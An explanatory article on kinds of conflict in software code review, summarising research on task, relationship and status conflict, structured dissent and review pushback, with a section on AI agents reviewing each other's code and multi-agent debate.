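# Constructive and destructive conflict in code review, and what it suggests for AI systems that critique each other

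## What happens in a code review, and what kinds of conflict arise there?

In a code review, someone other than the author inspects a proposed change to a computer program before it becomes part of the program. Such reviews are routine in professional software work. The author and reviewer have to settle whether to accept the change, rework it or drop it, and because one is judging what the other has made, disagreement is to be expected. Psychologists and management scholars have studied disagreement in working groups since the middle of the last century, and they separate arguments about the work from friction between people. This distinction can also be applied to AI systems, which now write code and criticise each other's code, but it is unclear how much of what holds for a team of programmers holds for them.

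### From submission to merge

Software engineers formalised code inspection in the 1970s as a highly structured procedure. The most common version today is lighter. Wurzel Gonçalves, Çalıklı and Bacchelli (2022), in *Interpersonal Conflicts During Code Review*, describe it as informal and asynchronous: reviewers look at one proposed change rather than the whole program, and exchange written comments with its author through a software tool, each replying when they can.

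Suppose a programmer at an online shop wants customers to be able to combine two discount vouchers. She edits her own copy of the program and submits the change for review with a short explanation. On GitHub, a widely used site for hosting code, this submission is called a pull request. Her colleagues can see which lines she has removed and added, and one of them attaches comments to particular lines. The reviewer asks what happens if the two vouchers together are worth more than the goods, and whether a variable could have a clearer name. The author renames the variable, argues that another part of the program already catches negative totals, and uploads a revised version for the reviewer to read. This continues until all the reviewers are satisfied or they decide to leave the change out. If they accept it, someone with the necessary rights merges it, which means adding it to the shared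 version that everyone else builds on.

Who holds those rights varies. In open-source projects that work by pull request, a member of the core team (the integrator) reviews outsiders' changes, asks for further work and decides when a change is good enough for the main version. Contributors to the Linux kernel email their changes to a mailing list and to the maintainer of the relevant part. Company teams can also talk directly, as authors and reviewers at Microsoft do, though most of the exchange at Microsoft runs through the review tool. In all these settings, the author needs the reviewer's consent more than the reviewer needs the author's, and much of the argument takes place in writing, often where others can read it.

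The main aim is to find as many problems as possible before the change goes into use. Some are defects, such as a negative total at the checkout. Others are maintainability problems, which would make it hard for a stranger to understand the code two years later and change it safely. Review also spreads knowledge, since at least one person besides the author has now read the code and could maintain it. These aims can conflict. A reviewer who will have to maintain the code may care a great deal about a variable name that doesn't matter to a reviewer looking for defects, and an author who wants to finish by Friday may not want further comments from either.

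### Four kinds of conflict

Task conflict is disagreement about the content or goals of the work. In the dispute over negative totals, for example, the author and reviewer hold different beliefs about what the program does, and a test could settle the question. In real reviews, people have such disagreements about features, security, speed and, very often, readability. Relationship conflict is friction between people that is not about the work. An example is a reviewer who has disliked the author since an earlier project and responds to her change by calling her careless, a remark that would apply equally to any code she wrote.

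*The Paradox of Team Conflict Revisited*, a statistical synthesis of studies of team conflict by Yuan, Yin and Sun, traces this distinction back to 1954 work by Harold Guetzkow and John Gyr. The management scholar Karen Jehn took it up in the 1990s, most influentially in a 1995 paper, and her terms have guided the field since. The distinction appealed to researchers partly because they hoped it would separate useful conflict from harmful conflict, but later results have complicated that hope.

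In 1997, after qualitative research on work groups, Jehn added process conflict, which is disagreement about how the work is organised and who does what. The voucher change would cause process conflict if the reviewer expected the author to write the missing tests and the author thought the testing team should, or if half the team wanted two reviewers for anything that touches payments. Yuan and colleagues point out that a debate about procedure overlaps with task conflict, while a struggle over who should do what overlaps with relationship conflict.

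Bendersky and Hays (2012), in *Status Conflict in Groups*, argued that Jehn's scheme left out status conflict, a struggle over relative rank within the group. They illustrated it with a scene from an accounting firm. Jimson had recently made partner, thanks largely to mentoring from his colleague Vega. He boasted about his latest engagements and joked that he would be mentoring Vega from now on. Vega replied that partners at the firm are reserved, and that too much confidence could lead to ruin. The two were contesting their relative rank, not an account or a procedure.

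The equivalent in code review might be a recent hire who blocks a change by the team's longest-serving programmer, or a programmer who answers every comment by mentioning how long he has worked on the system. Such a dispute is hard to settle by compromise because one person can gain rank only if another loses it, whereas two people who disagree over a design can often find one that suits both. It also draws in bystanders, since a person's rank depends on what the rest of the group will recognise, and its result lasts beyond the review. Review tools lend themselves to such disputes because the whole team can look up who overruled whom.

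Real conflicts rarely fit only one definition. Bendersky and Hays followed 25 business students in five teams for ten weeks. The students taped all their meetings and copied a researcher into their emails, which together contained 259 episodes of conflict. An episode could have several labels, and 47% involved status in some way. The teams had no formal hierarchy, so members still had to work out their rank, and the share may well be lower among programmers with job titles. Conflicts in code review can also fit several labels. A developer told Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues that a reviewer might leave fifty comments about whether to indent by two spaces or four. That argument is about readability, but also about whose taste becomes the rule.

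### Constructive and destructive handling

What a conflict is about does not show how it will turn out. To help explain outcomes, the social psychologist Morton Deutsch distinguished conflict from competition in *Conflicts: Productive and Destructive*, a 1968 lecture that Shanava reprints in *კონფლიქტების მართვა*, a Georgian course reader on managing conflict. For Deutsch, a conflict exists wherever activities are incompatible, so that one action obstructs another or makes it less effective. The parties' goals may still be compatible. He and his wife, for example, disagree about which lotion is better for their son's mosquito bites, though both want him to feel better. Competition is the narrower case in which one party's chance of success falls as the other's rises. An author and a reviewer who both want a working program are in the parents' position, at least at first.

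Deutsch calls a conflict clearly destructive when everyone in it is dissatisfied with the outcome and feels they have lost, and clearly constructive when everyone is satisfied and feels they have gained. Most real conflicts fall somewhere between. The outcome depends heavily on how the parties treat the conflict, a view Deutsch came to through an early experiment that Coleman (2018) recounts in *Ten Major Scientific Contributions*. Deutsch worked with groups of psychology students. In half of the classes, the members of each group competed with one another for grades. In the rest, every member received the group's average. Conflicts arose in every group. Students who competed tended to see them as fights to win, and became defensive or attacked, while students who shared a grade tended to see them as common problems blocking their goal.

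Deutsch later wrote in *Destructive Conflict and Oppression* (2004) that a conflict will probably be constructive if the parties see it as a problem to work on together, and destructive if they see it as a contest with a winner and a loser. Each approach also reinforces itself. Competition leads to suspicion and poor communication, which provoke more competition. This is why a destructive conflict tends to spread to new issues and new people, and can continue after everyone has forgotten how it began.

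Any of the four kinds of conflict can end constructively or destructively. The dispute over negative totals is a task conflict whichever way it goes. Author and reviewer may write a test together, look at the result and move on. Or each may refuse to give way, recruit colleagues and start delaying the other's later changes, so that a purely technical dispute ends destructively. A relationship conflict can also end well. In his 1968 lecture, Deutsch mentions marital quarrels that clear up unspoken misunderstandings and bring a couple closer, and two programmers who finally discuss an old grievance may review each other's code better afterwards. Status conflict is the hardest to end to everyone's satisfaction because, as Bendersky and Hays explain, one person gains rank only when someone else loses it.

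The absence of conflict is not in itself a good sign either. Deutsch describes a scholar who shows a theory to colleagues and thinks harder about it because one of them produces data that do not fit. Code review likewise assumes that objections can improve the work, so a reviewer who approves everything to keep the peace has failed to review it.

Deutsch judged a conflict's outcome by how satisfied the participants were. That criterion needs adjusting for code review, because an author and a reviewer can both be satisfied after approving a change that overcharges thousands of customers. It makes more sense to call a review conflict constructive when the way people handle it leaves both the decision and the group better off, and destructive when it leaves both worse off. Some conflicts have mixed results, such as a harsh exchange that removes a defect but drives away a contributor.

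### A stricter definition

Researchers disagree about what counts as a conflict. Barki and Hartwick (2004), in *Conceptualizing the Construct of Interpersonal Conflict*, complained that studies were hard to compare because there was no clear definition. They defined interpersonal conflict as a process between parties who depend on each other, in which the parties perceive a disagreement, perceive interference with their goals, and react to both with negative emotion. Their definition requires all three, so disagreement alone is not enough. A conflict in this sense can be about the task or the relationship.

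Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues apply the definition to an email sent to the Linux kernel mailing list about a pull request for version 4.3. They identify emotion in the sender's report of being upset, disagreement in the claim that one understandable condition could have replaced the code, and interference in the harsh wording, which went to a mailing list and was likely to distress the code's author. Interference is the weakest match of the three, since a reviewer who withholds approval for weeks, or keeps asking for more changes than the matter needs, interferes with an author's goals more directly.

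Which disagreements count as conflict depends on the definition. If an author and a reviewer calmly disagree about negative totals, run a test and carry on, they have had a task conflict by Jehn's definition but no interpersonal conflict by Barki and Hartwick's.

### AI systems as authors and reviewers

The definitions differ more when neither party is human. A language model is an AI system that produces text, including program code. Its developers train it on a very large body of writing to predict what comes next, then train it further to follow instructions. An agent is a language model that acts in steps, using tools or sending messages to others. Ordinary software carries out each action the model's output specifies, such as opening a file or running a test, and returns the result as text, which the model uses to produce its next step.

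By 2026, agents can fill both roles in a review. Given a request to let customers combine two vouchers, one agent finds the relevant files, edits them, runs the tests, fixes what fails and opens a pull request. Another agent receives the changed lines, usually with some of the surrounding code, and writes comments. With the right tools, it can also run the program. The first agent then uses the comments to revise its change. A person may make the final decision, or the team may use an automatic rule, such as accepting the change if all tests pass and the reviewing agent approves. The author and reviewer may be the same underlying model with different instructions, in which case the reviewer may miss what the author missed. Human teams have nothing quite like this arrangement.

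In multi-agent debate, several agents answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own over one or more rounds. For example, three agents might each judge separately whether the voucher change can produce a negative total. Each then reads the other two answers and the reasons for them, and answers again. After a set number of rounds, the procedure takes the most common answer or passes the dispute to a judge, which can be a person, another model or a test. Despite the name, the agents need not take opposing sides, and all three may agree from the start.

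Whether AI systems that critique each other can be in conflict depends on the definition. Barki and Hartwick's definition of interpersonal conflict requires emotion, so machines without emotions cannot have such a conflict. They can meet the rest of the definition, because a reviewing agent's verdict can contradict the author's and its refusal to approve can block the author's task. They can have a task conflict under Jehn's definition, which requires only disagreement about the work. Jehn's tradition speaks of *perceived* differences, and nobody has shown that a language model perceives anything, but for the study of review it is probably enough that one agent's output contradicts another's and that each changes in response. Agents can have process conflict in the same sense, for example when two are instructed to rewrite the same function.

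It is less clear how relationship and status conflict apply to AI agents. A model can produce an insulting comment without holding a grudge, and an instruction can describe one agent as the senior engineer without giving it any ambition to keep that status. But these words are still part of the input from which the other agent produces its next answer, so an insult or a job title could change its verdict even if neither agent can take offence.

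## When does disagreement improve a human group's decisions?

In the 1990s, many management scholars thought that disagreement about the work (task conflict) helped a group, while personal friction (relationship conflict) harmed it. Jehn argued that people who disagree about the work examine it more closely, which should help on complex tasks with no standard solution. She expected argument to interfere with routine work, where a good procedure already exists. By 2000, management textbooks were teaching that task conflict is largely useful.

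De Dreu and Weingart (2003), in *Task Versus Relationship Conflict, Team Performance, and Team Member Satisfaction*, contrast this with the view that a little conflict makes people think harder, but more of it takes up attention they need for the work, whatever the conflict is about. They cite an experiment in which Carnevale and Probst led participants to expect a negotiation. Those who expected it to be cooperative thought more flexibly and solved problems more creatively than a control group, while those who expected it to be hostile became much less flexible and creative.

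### Three meta-analyses

Most of the evidence comes from surveys of workplace teams and student project groups. Members are asked, for example, how often they disagree about the work or how much friction and anger there is in the group. Researchers then compare each team's answers with its performance, which may be measured by a supervisor's rating, a project grade or a company's profits. A meta-analysis pools the results of many such studies.

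Each study yields a correlation between conflict and performance, which can range from −1 to 1. A negative correlation means that teams reporting more conflict tend to perform worse. Questionnaires and ratings are imprecise, which makes a real correlation look weaker than it is. Meta-analysts correct for this by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. For instance, if the reliabilities are .6 and .9, an observed correlation of −.20 becomes about −.27. The corrected average across studies is written ρ (rho).

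De Dreu and Weingart pooled 30 studies and found a correlation of ρ = −.23 between task conflict and performance, almost the same as the −.22 for relationship conflict. They excluded one outlier, Jehn's 1994 study, in which teams with more task conflict performed much better. Including it changed the average for task conflict to −.20. They concluded that it was safe to stop assuming that task conflict improves performance.

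Nine years later, the results were different. De Wit (2013), in *The paradox of intragroup conflict*, a thesis with a chapter based on a 2012 article with Lindred Greer and Karen Jehn, covers 116 studies. Task conflict had almost no average relationship with performance (−.01), while relationship and process conflict were still harmful (−.16 and −.15). When the three researchers analyzed only the studies available in 2003, they found the earlier pattern again, so the difference came from the newer research. One change was that the number of studies of decision-making teams had grown from five to 23.

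The most recent of the three, by Yuan and colleagues, draws on 268 samples of teams and includes status conflict. Across 211 samples, they found a correlation of ρ = −.09 between task conflict and performance, with a 95% confidence interval from −.14 to −.04. The negative correlations for the other three kinds of conflict were clearly stronger.

| Kind of conflict | De Dreu and Weingart | de Wit | Yuan and colleagues |
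|---|---|---|---|
| Task | −.23 | −.01 | −.09 |
| Relationship | −.22 | −.16 | −.28 |
| Process | not covered | −.15 | −.33 |
| Status | not covered | not covered | −.38 |

These results held up under some obvious checks. In their *Online Appendix*, Yuan and colleagues looked for signs that journals had favoured certain results, and found none for task conflict. For the other three kinds of conflict, the test suggested that some strongly negative results were missing, so the true relationships may be slightly more negative. A different correction for unreliable questionnaires made all four relationships a little weaker but did not change their order.

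The average correlation of −.09 is too small for a manager to predict much about a team's performance from how much it argues about its work. If conflict and performance are both normally distributed, a team with above-average task conflict has about a 53% chance of below-average performance, compared with about 62% for a team with above-average status conflict.

Whether a conflict is constructive also depends on more than performance, since the members usually have to work together again. Task conflict does worse on trust and satisfaction than on performance. De Wit reports that it correlates at −.45 with trust within the group and at −.24 with members' satisfaction. For relationship conflict, the correlations are −.53 and −.54.

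### The spread around the average

The average is near zero more because task conflict helps some teams and harms others than because it rarely matters. After removing the variation expected by chance, Yuan and colleagues estimate that the correlation between task conflict and performance varies across settings with a standard deviation of .30.

They do not convert this into a share of settings, but the share can be calculated if the correlations follow a normal distribution. Zero is .09 above the mean, or 0.3 standard deviations, so teams with more task conflict perform better in about 38% of settings. In about a quarter of settings, the correlation is above .10. For relationship conflict, with a mean of −.28 and a standard deviation of .26, the correlation is positive in only about 14% of settings. The same calculation gives 7% for process conflict and 1% for status conflict, though the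 estimate for status conflict comes from just 15 samples.

### When task conflict does less harm

In all three meta-analyses, task conflict did more harm where it occurred together with relationship conflict. De Dreu and Weingart found that task conflict had a correlation of −.10 with performance in studies where the two kinds of conflict were less closely correlated than average, and −.35 in studies where they were more closely correlated. Yuan and colleagues found the same tendency in a much larger set of studies. Their equation predicts that task conflict's correlation with performance will be close to zero where its correlation with relationship conflict is .2, and about −.25 where its correlation with relationship conflict is .8. One explanation is that people who already dislike each other take a technical objection as an attack. Trust seems to help, since Simons and Peterson found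 in 2000 that the two kinds of conflict are less closely linked in teams whose members trust each other.

De Wit also held relationship and process conflict statistically constant, and found that task conflict then had a small positive association with performance (.15, with a confidence interval that starts at zero). This is the best support in the survey evidence for Jehn's original idea, but de Wit advises caution because the underlying studies differed so much. The result also applies to few teams, because the different kinds of conflict usually occur together.

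The correlation between task conflict and performance also depends on how performance is measured. Yuan and colleagues found that task conflict had a correlation of −.21 with general team effectiveness, .05 with innovation and .19 with decision quality. The last figure is weak evidence that task conflict helps code review, which is a kind of decision, because it comes from only eight samples and its confidence interval runs from −.29 to .67. De Wit suggests that the difference between measures arises partly because general ratings are more subjective. Someone who has sat through weeks of argument may rate the team poorly even if its decisions were good.

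De Wit found a correlation of .09 for top management teams, compared with −.21 for teams lower down. Senior managers may be better at keeping an argument from becoming personal, and the two kinds of conflict were less closely linked in their teams. However, Yuan and colleagues found no reliable difference between top management and other teams.

Studies disagree about how the type of work changes the effect of task conflict. De Dreu and Weingart found that task conflict did no harm in production teams, where the work is routine, but did harm project and decision-making teams, the opposite of what Jehn had predicted. De Wit found no difference after controlling for other factors. Yuan and colleagues found the most harm in production and service teams, as Jehn would have expected. Code review includes both routine fixes and disputes about design, so none of these results transfers easily to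 it.

Team size and culture may also matter. Yuan and colleagues found that task conflict did more harm in larger teams and less in individualistic countries. They also found less harm in samples where task conflict was common, perhaps because those teams had learned to deal with it, but this result disappeared when they considered several factors together.

The wording of the questionnaire may also matter. Jehn's standard questions are about conflicts and disagreements, while a newer set by Kristin Behfar and colleagues is about debates and discussions. Studies using the newer questions reported a weaker link with relationship conflict and a more favourable link with performance, though the difference for performance was no longer reliable under other statistical corrections. Even so, people who remember a "disagreement" may be remembering a worse experience than people who remember a "debate".

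### Limits of the survey evidence

These studies measure the conflict that team members remember and report. Yuan and colleagues left out studies in which outside observers judged how much conflict there was. Two programmers who calmly settle the question of negative totals with a test might not think of it as a disagreement when they fill out a questionnaire a month later. If people forget the disagreements they settled easily, the surveys will make task conflict look more harmful than it is.

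The direction of causation is also unclear. Missing deadlines can give a team more to argue about, and De Dreu and Weingart think that poor performance may lead to conflict more strongly than some kinds of conflict improve performance. Yuan and colleagues found a more negative relationship between conflict and performance when researchers measured both at the same time, and when team members rated their own performance. Both patterns suggest that some of the apparent harm comes from how researchers measured conflict and performance.

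Another weakness of the conditions in the previous section is that they describe differences between studies, not between teams. De Wit warns that a study in which task and relationship conflict are closely correlated is not the same as a team with a lot of both, so the result for studies may not hold for an individual team.

The main limitation of this research for code review is that all of it concerns teams, while many reviews involve just one author and one reviewer. Yuan and colleagues explicitly warn against applying their findings to pairs. A pair has no majority and no bystander to calm things down, though it also has fewer people who can take sides.

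### How teams handle their differences

The amount of conflict predicts little, but the way people handle it may predict more. *Moving Beyond Relationship and Task Conflict* (DeChurch, Mesmer-Magnus and Doty, 2013) pooled 45 studies of 3,218 teams to test this. It distinguished the conflict a team perceives from what its members do about it. Collaborating means looking for a solution that everyone can accept, competing means holding firmly to one's own side, and avoiding means keeping away from the issue. A fourth approach, openness, means encouraging people to state opposing views directly.

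How teams handled conflict explained more of the variation in their performance than how much conflict they had or what kind it was. Task and relationship conflict together accounted for 3% of the variation between teams, and adding collaboration, competition and avoidance accounted for a further 13%. When the researchers entered these three ways of handling conflict first, they accounted for 15%, and the amount and kind of conflict added only 2%. Teams that were open or collaborative performed better (ρ = .33 and .31), and teams that competed or avoided conflict performed worse (−.23 and −.17). Members of open or collaborative teams also tended to feel better about their team.

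These results agree with Deutsch's view that the outcome of a conflict depends on whether people see it as a common problem or a contest. But they are still correlations, with many of the same weaknesses. Members of a successful team may remember their arguments as collaborative because things went well, and being open-minded is easier in a team that is not failing. DeChurch and colleagues also excluded studies of pairs. To show that a way of arguing improves decisions, a researcher has to assign it to some groups and not to others.

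### Devil's advocates and rival plans

Management researchers have run experiments on whether disagreement improves decisions since the 1970s, mostly on business strategy. They concentrated on two procedures. In devil's advocacy, someone attacks a proposal to test it, whether or not they believe the objections. Dialectical inquiry also requires a rival proposal, which Cosier regards as the fundamental difference between the two.

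Suppose the shop's programmers tried both methods on the voucher change. A devil's advocate would attack the assumptions behind it, such as the author's belief that another part of the program catches negative totals. The author would have to defend or fix the change. Under dialectical inquiry, a second programmer would start from the opposite assumption and design another way to combine vouchers. The team would argue over both designs before choosing one or building a third.

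Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan compared these procedures with ordinary consensus in *Group Approaches for Improving Strategic Decision Making* (1986). Small groups of business students studied a company's situation and recommended what it should do. In the groups that used dialectical inquiry, one half prepared a recommendation and the other half prepared a rival one based on contrary assumptions. In the devil's advocacy groups, one half criticised the other's recommendation until both could accept a revised version. The consensus groups talked until they agreed.

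Both forms of organised conflict led to better recommendations and better underlying assumptions than consensus did, and dialectical inquiry produced the best assumptions. But members of the consensus groups were more satisfied, more willing to accept the group's decision and more willing to go on working together. This is a drawback of organised conflict for a team that has to carry out its own decisions and keep working together.

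Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision‐making*, used new data to examine why the procedures worked. They compared each group's result with the average quality of its members' individual work. Groups that used either form of organised conflict did significantly better than that average. Consensus groups, which talked until everyone agreed, did not. This is a modest standard, because a group can beat its average member and still do worse than its best member.

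The loss of satisfaction may be avoidable. *The Boundaries Extended* (1991) describes two experiments in which business students and experienced managers ran companies in a simulation game. Dialectical inquiry gave them better long-term positions than either of the other methods, and they were more satisfied with it, possibly because a game, unlike a written case, lets people see the results of their arguments.

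Other researchers used an easier comparison. They gave all participants a staff expert's plan, but gave only some a critique or a rival plan as well. *Effects of Planning Aids and Presentation Media on Performance and Affective Responses*, a 1984 experiment with this design, described the earlier results as conflicting. Charles Schwenk later reviewed the research on devil's advocacy, in 1990, and found, according to De Dreu and Weingart, that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgments than people who were not. In *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, Valacich and Schwenk likewise conclude that both procedures improve on unchallenged expert advice. In programming, the equivalent of unchallenged advice is merging a change without review. These experiments therefore support having a critic more firmly than they support any particular form of criticism.

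### Sincere and assigned dissent

A manager can appoint a devil's advocate, but everyone knows that the advocate is playing a part, which may weaken the effect of the dissent. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers tested this in *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001). Some groups included a person who sincerely held a minority view, and others had a devil's advocate who argued for the same view. The three versions of the advocate differed in what the group knew about the advocate's real opinion. The sincere dissenter prompted people to think of more and better solutions than any of the three advocates did.

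The arguments were similar, so the difference seems to come from how people received them. When a colleague believes that the voucher code can produce a negative total, the author has to consider that the colleague may be right. If the colleague objects only because it is their job, the author can answer politely and think no further. A sincere dissenter also takes a social risk by standing alone, which can suggest that the objection matters.

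This is consistent with the strategy experiments, which compared appointed critics with no critic or with ordinary discussion. Nemeth and colleagues compared them with people who sincerely disagreed. Together, the results suggest that an appointed critic is better than none but a poor substitute for a person who disagrees. A team can't produce sincere disagreement on demand, but it can choose reviewers who are likely to see a change differently and make it safe for them to say so.

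### When people know different things

Disagreement is especially useful when no one has all the relevant facts. For example, three programmers might have to choose between two designs, A and B. All three know the four points in favour of B. There are six points in favour of A, but each programmer knows only two, which the others don't know. Each therefore sees four reasons for B and two for A, and prefers B. If they pooled what they knew, they would count six reasons for A and four for B. Psychologists call this arrangement a hidden profile.

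The danger is that the three will agree before they share what they know. If each says that B looks better, nobody has a reason to mention the facts that would have changed their minds. Their agreement feels like confirmation, but all three are relying on the same four points.

In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) asked 135 groups of three to choose the best of four job candidates. No member could identify the best candidate from their own information alone. Groups whose members all initially preferred the same wrong candidate hardly ever chose the best one. Groups that began with different preferences did so significantly more often, even when every member's first choice was wrong. They did better still if one member already favoured the best candidate.

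The case in which everyone starts out wrong is the most informative, because no one began with the correct view and could persuade the others of it, so the improvement had to come from the discussion. In the study, groups with dissent discussed the candidates more intensively and were less biased in which information they brought up. People who have to defend a preference mention facts they would otherwise keep to themselves.

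Research on team decisions by John Hollenbeck and colleagues, which De Dreu and Weingart cite, supports the idea that, all else being equal, team members contribute more as a unit when their recommendations are not closely correlated. A second opinion that always matches the first adds nothing. The "all else being equal" condition matters because a reviewer who disagrees out of poor judgment doesn't help.

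The experiments and the surveys measure different things, which may be why their findings seem to conflict. In the experiments, people start with different opinions, work on a single problem with a clear shared goal, and then part. In the surveys, people report how much conflict they have had over weeks or months with colleagues they will meet again. De Wit found some evidence that task conflict is more harmful in workplaces than in laboratories and classrooms, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Differences of opinion at the start of a discussion can be valuable even if long-running disputes are not.

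### Constructive controversy

Constructive controversy is a way to get the benefits of disagreement without turning it into a contest. The educational psychologists David and Roger Johnson developed it for the classroom from Deutsch's work on cooperation. A group of four divides into two pairs, and each pair receives one side of a question. The procedure then has five steps:

1. Each pair researches its position and prepares the best case for it.
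2. The pairs present their cases to each other.
3. They discuss the question openly, challenge each other's evidence and defend their own.
4. They exchange sides, and each pair presents the other's case as fairly and strongly as it can.
5. Everyone stops arguing for a side, and the group works out a joint conclusion from the best evidence on both.

The last two steps distinguish this procedure from an ordinary debate. People who know they will have to present the opposing case have a reason to listen to it. Nobody can win, because the group produces one answer together. In the voucher dispute, the reviewer would have to explain why the author believes negative totals cannot occur, and the author would have to explain how they could. They would then decide together what to test.

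*Energizing Learning* (Johnson and Johnson, 2009) summarises experiments in which students learned more this way than through debate, discussion that avoided disagreement, or working alone. Dean Tjosvold applied the idea to workplaces, using the term for open-minded discussion of opposing views, whether or not it followed the five steps. De Dreu and Weingart cite research by Tjosvold and others in which task conflict had good effects when team members saw their goals as cooperative. The figure of .33 between openness and performance in the meta-analysis by DeChurch and colleagues comes partly from studies in this tradition.

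Success in the classroom does not guarantee better code reviews, because learning about a topic is a different goal from making a correct decision. The workplace studies also have a problem of definition. A team that reports discussing its differences openly and respectfully has already reported that it handles them well, so it would be surprising if it did badly. DeChurch and colleagues also combined Tjosvold's measures with other measures of group openness, and noted that nobody had tested how far openness differs from collaboration. Their figure is therefore stronger evidence for the benefit of a general attitude than for that of the Johnsons' procedure.

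The procedure also relies on assigned positions, which Nemeth and colleagues found less stimulating than sincere ones. Exchanging sides may partly make up for this, because each person has to think through both cases rather than answer an opponent who is only playing a part. An experiment comparing the full procedure with sincere dissent on the same decision would settle the question better than the existing studies can.

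### Direct but not forceful

Even a sincere objection can go wrong if it is expressed badly. Weingart, Behfar and colleagues distinguish two features of expression in *The Directness and Oppositional Intensity of Conflict Expression* (2015). Directness is how explicitly someone tells the other person that they disagree. Oppositional intensity is how forcefully they oppose that person, for example by refusing to change position or trying to undermine them.

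People often confuse directness with intensity, as if being clear required being harsh. A reviewer can be direct without being intense by writing that the total goes below zero when two ten-pound vouchers apply to a fifteen-pound order, and asking where the program prevents this. Calling the code hopeless and refusing to look at it again until the author starts over would be both direct and intense. A vague remark that the approach is "interesting" is neither, and may leave the author unaware of the problem. A reviewer can also be indirect and intense, by saying nothing to the author while delaying approval and complaining to the rest of the team.

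Weingart and colleagues argue that a conflict is most likely to go well when people express disagreement directly and with low intensity. The other person learns what the objection is and has less reason to become defensive. Indirect expression leaves people unsure what the objection is, while high intensity draws their attention to the threat and away from the content. When each side responds in kind, the conflict can escalate quickly.

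Their article offers a theory rather than an experiment, but other findings fit it. Lovelace, Shapiro and Weingart, whom De Dreu and Weingart cite, found that disagreement harmed teams less when members expressed it collaboratively rather than contentiously. Tsai and Bendersky reported in 2016 that people who express a task conflict as a debate, rather than as a disagreement, seem more receptive to dissenting opinions. If a colleague seems willing to listen, people are more likely to tell them a fact that nobody else in the group knows.

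## How does a disagreement over code become personal?

Suppose the reviewer of the voucher change writes that the total can fall below zero. The author has worked on the change for three days and wonders why he is bringing this up. She remembers that he opposed combined vouchers when the team planned them, and concludes that he is trying to delay the feature. Instead of testing whether the total can go negative, she responds to the motive she has guessed, writing that some people find it hard to accept a decision. He was thinking only of negative totals, but now he has to respond to an accusation.

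### Guessing at motives

Psychologists call a mistaken guess of this kind a misattribution. Günter, van Emmerik and colleagues (2016), in *When Task Conflict Becomes Personal*, explain why it happens so readily. People identify almost at once with any position they take in an argument, so criticism of it feels like a threat to themselves. They respond by dismissing the critic's suggestions and clinging to their first view, and the critic may take this as hostility and retaliate. Misattribution is especially likely when the stakes are high and the opinions are hard to justify.

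Simons and Peterson (2000), in *Task conflict and relationship conflict in top management teams*, considered two explanations besides misattribution for why arguments about work and personal friction so often occur together. People may argue so harshly that they cause offence whatever their motive. Or they may already dislike each other and mistake that friction for a dispute about the work. If misattribution is to blame, trust should weaken the link, because people give a trusted colleague the benefit of the doubt. Trust did weaken it in the 70 top management teams they studied, and they found only weak evidence that harsh tactics mattered. The evidence for misattribution is indirect, since they inferred it from the effect of trust. Members of a team that has had few quarrels will also find it easier to trust each other.

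Günter and colleagues followed teams over time, which gives a better idea of what leads to what. In March, April and June 2010, employees of a Dutch care organisation answered the same questions about disagreement, friction and performance in their teams. Across all 60 teams, friction did not grow faster where members disagreed more about their work, although the researchers had expected it to. Disagreement made a difference only where members thought their team was performing poorly. Among those teams, friction fell by 0.13 points a month on a five-point scale where there was little disagreement, and did not change reliably where there was a lot. Disagreement therefore seems to have kept friction from falling rather than created it.

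Günter and colleagues think that members of a successful team are proud to belong to it and overlook slights for its sake. They did not measure this pride, and no more than 35% of employees gave usable answers in any round. If the result holds for programmers, a blunt review is riskier the week after a failed release than the week after a successful one.

### What programmers argue about

Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues interviewed 22 developers, from students to managers, about conflict in code review. All but one had experienced it, and half encountered it regularly. Twelve described conflicts about whether code was readable and easy to maintain, while only three described conflicts about what features the program should have or whether they were complete. Seven mentioned colleagues who ignored the team's conventions. These figures count the people who raised each subject, so they only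 roughly indicate how often each kind of conflict happens.

Developers easily quarrel over readability because it is hard to prove who is right. A test can show whether a total falls below zero, but not whether one variable name is clearer than another, so whoever gives way may reasonably wonder why they had to. The developer who complained of fifty comments about indentation said there was nothing to discuss, because neither style had advantages.

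Authors and reviewers also work from different information. One developer described being late with a feature the boss was pressing for, then receiving review comments that would take two more days to address. The reviewer may not have known about the deadline, and the author may not have realized this. In other cases, the two disagreed about when a change was finished, as the author wanted code that worked and the reviewer wanted it to follow the principles of the language too.

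Some of the interviews contain clear examples of misattribution. One developer took a request for an improvement to mean that they should have got it right the first time, while recognising that the reviewer might only have wanted better code. Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues conclude that these are non-technical conflicts about technical issues.

Much of this conflict never becomes an open argument. Developers block each other's changes, ignore requests and force colleagues to write code that those colleagues consider wrong. Some also join reviews where they aren't needed, to keep control of the code, or write unusually long explanations. Others trade comments for an hour without either side changing its position. The researchers recruited partly through their own contacts and think they missed the most stubborn developers, so the interviewees probably described other people's stubbornness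 more often than their own.

### Reviews that go back and forth

Interviews can't show how common these conflicts are. In *Predicting Developers' Negative Feelings about Code Review* (2020), Egelman, Murphy-Hill and colleagues combined a survey of 1,317 developers at Google with records from the company's review software. They studied what they call pushback, an author's sense of needless personal conflict while a reviewer is holding up a change. Most developers were satisfied with code review, though 57% had a bad experience at least once a quarter, and many of these were probably just delays. Based on 606 authors' ratings of particular reviews of their own code, the researchers estimated that 2% of reviews involved interpersonal conflict and 3% were frustrating. The true figures could be higher, because some respondents may have been reluctant to accuse a colleague.

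In their comments, authors guessed at reviewers' motives. They tended to blame circumstances when a reviewer was merely silent, but were more suspicious when they sensed a conflict. One thought the reviewer wanted a particular migration for a promotion application, and another thought the reviewer was trying to reopen a decision from months before. A third had tried to assume good intentions but remembered a heated argument over another project a few weeks earlier, and couldn't tell whether it was a factor. Some authors blamed themselves and wrote that their skills were too weak.

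Egelman and colleagues then tested whether they could detect pushback from the records alone. They set three thresholds for a long review: reviewers spent more than 48 minutes on it, the author spent more than 112 minutes getting it from submission to merge, or it went through at least nine rounds of comments. About a tenth of reviews met each threshold. Authors felt very differently about reviews that met all three than about reviews that met none.

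| What the author reported | No threshold passed | All three passed |
|---|---|---|
| Frustration | 1% | 27% |
| Interpersonal conflict | 0% | 22% |
| Approval withheld too long | 4% | 27% |
| Too many changes requested | 1% | 16% |
| At least one form of pushback | 7% | 49% |

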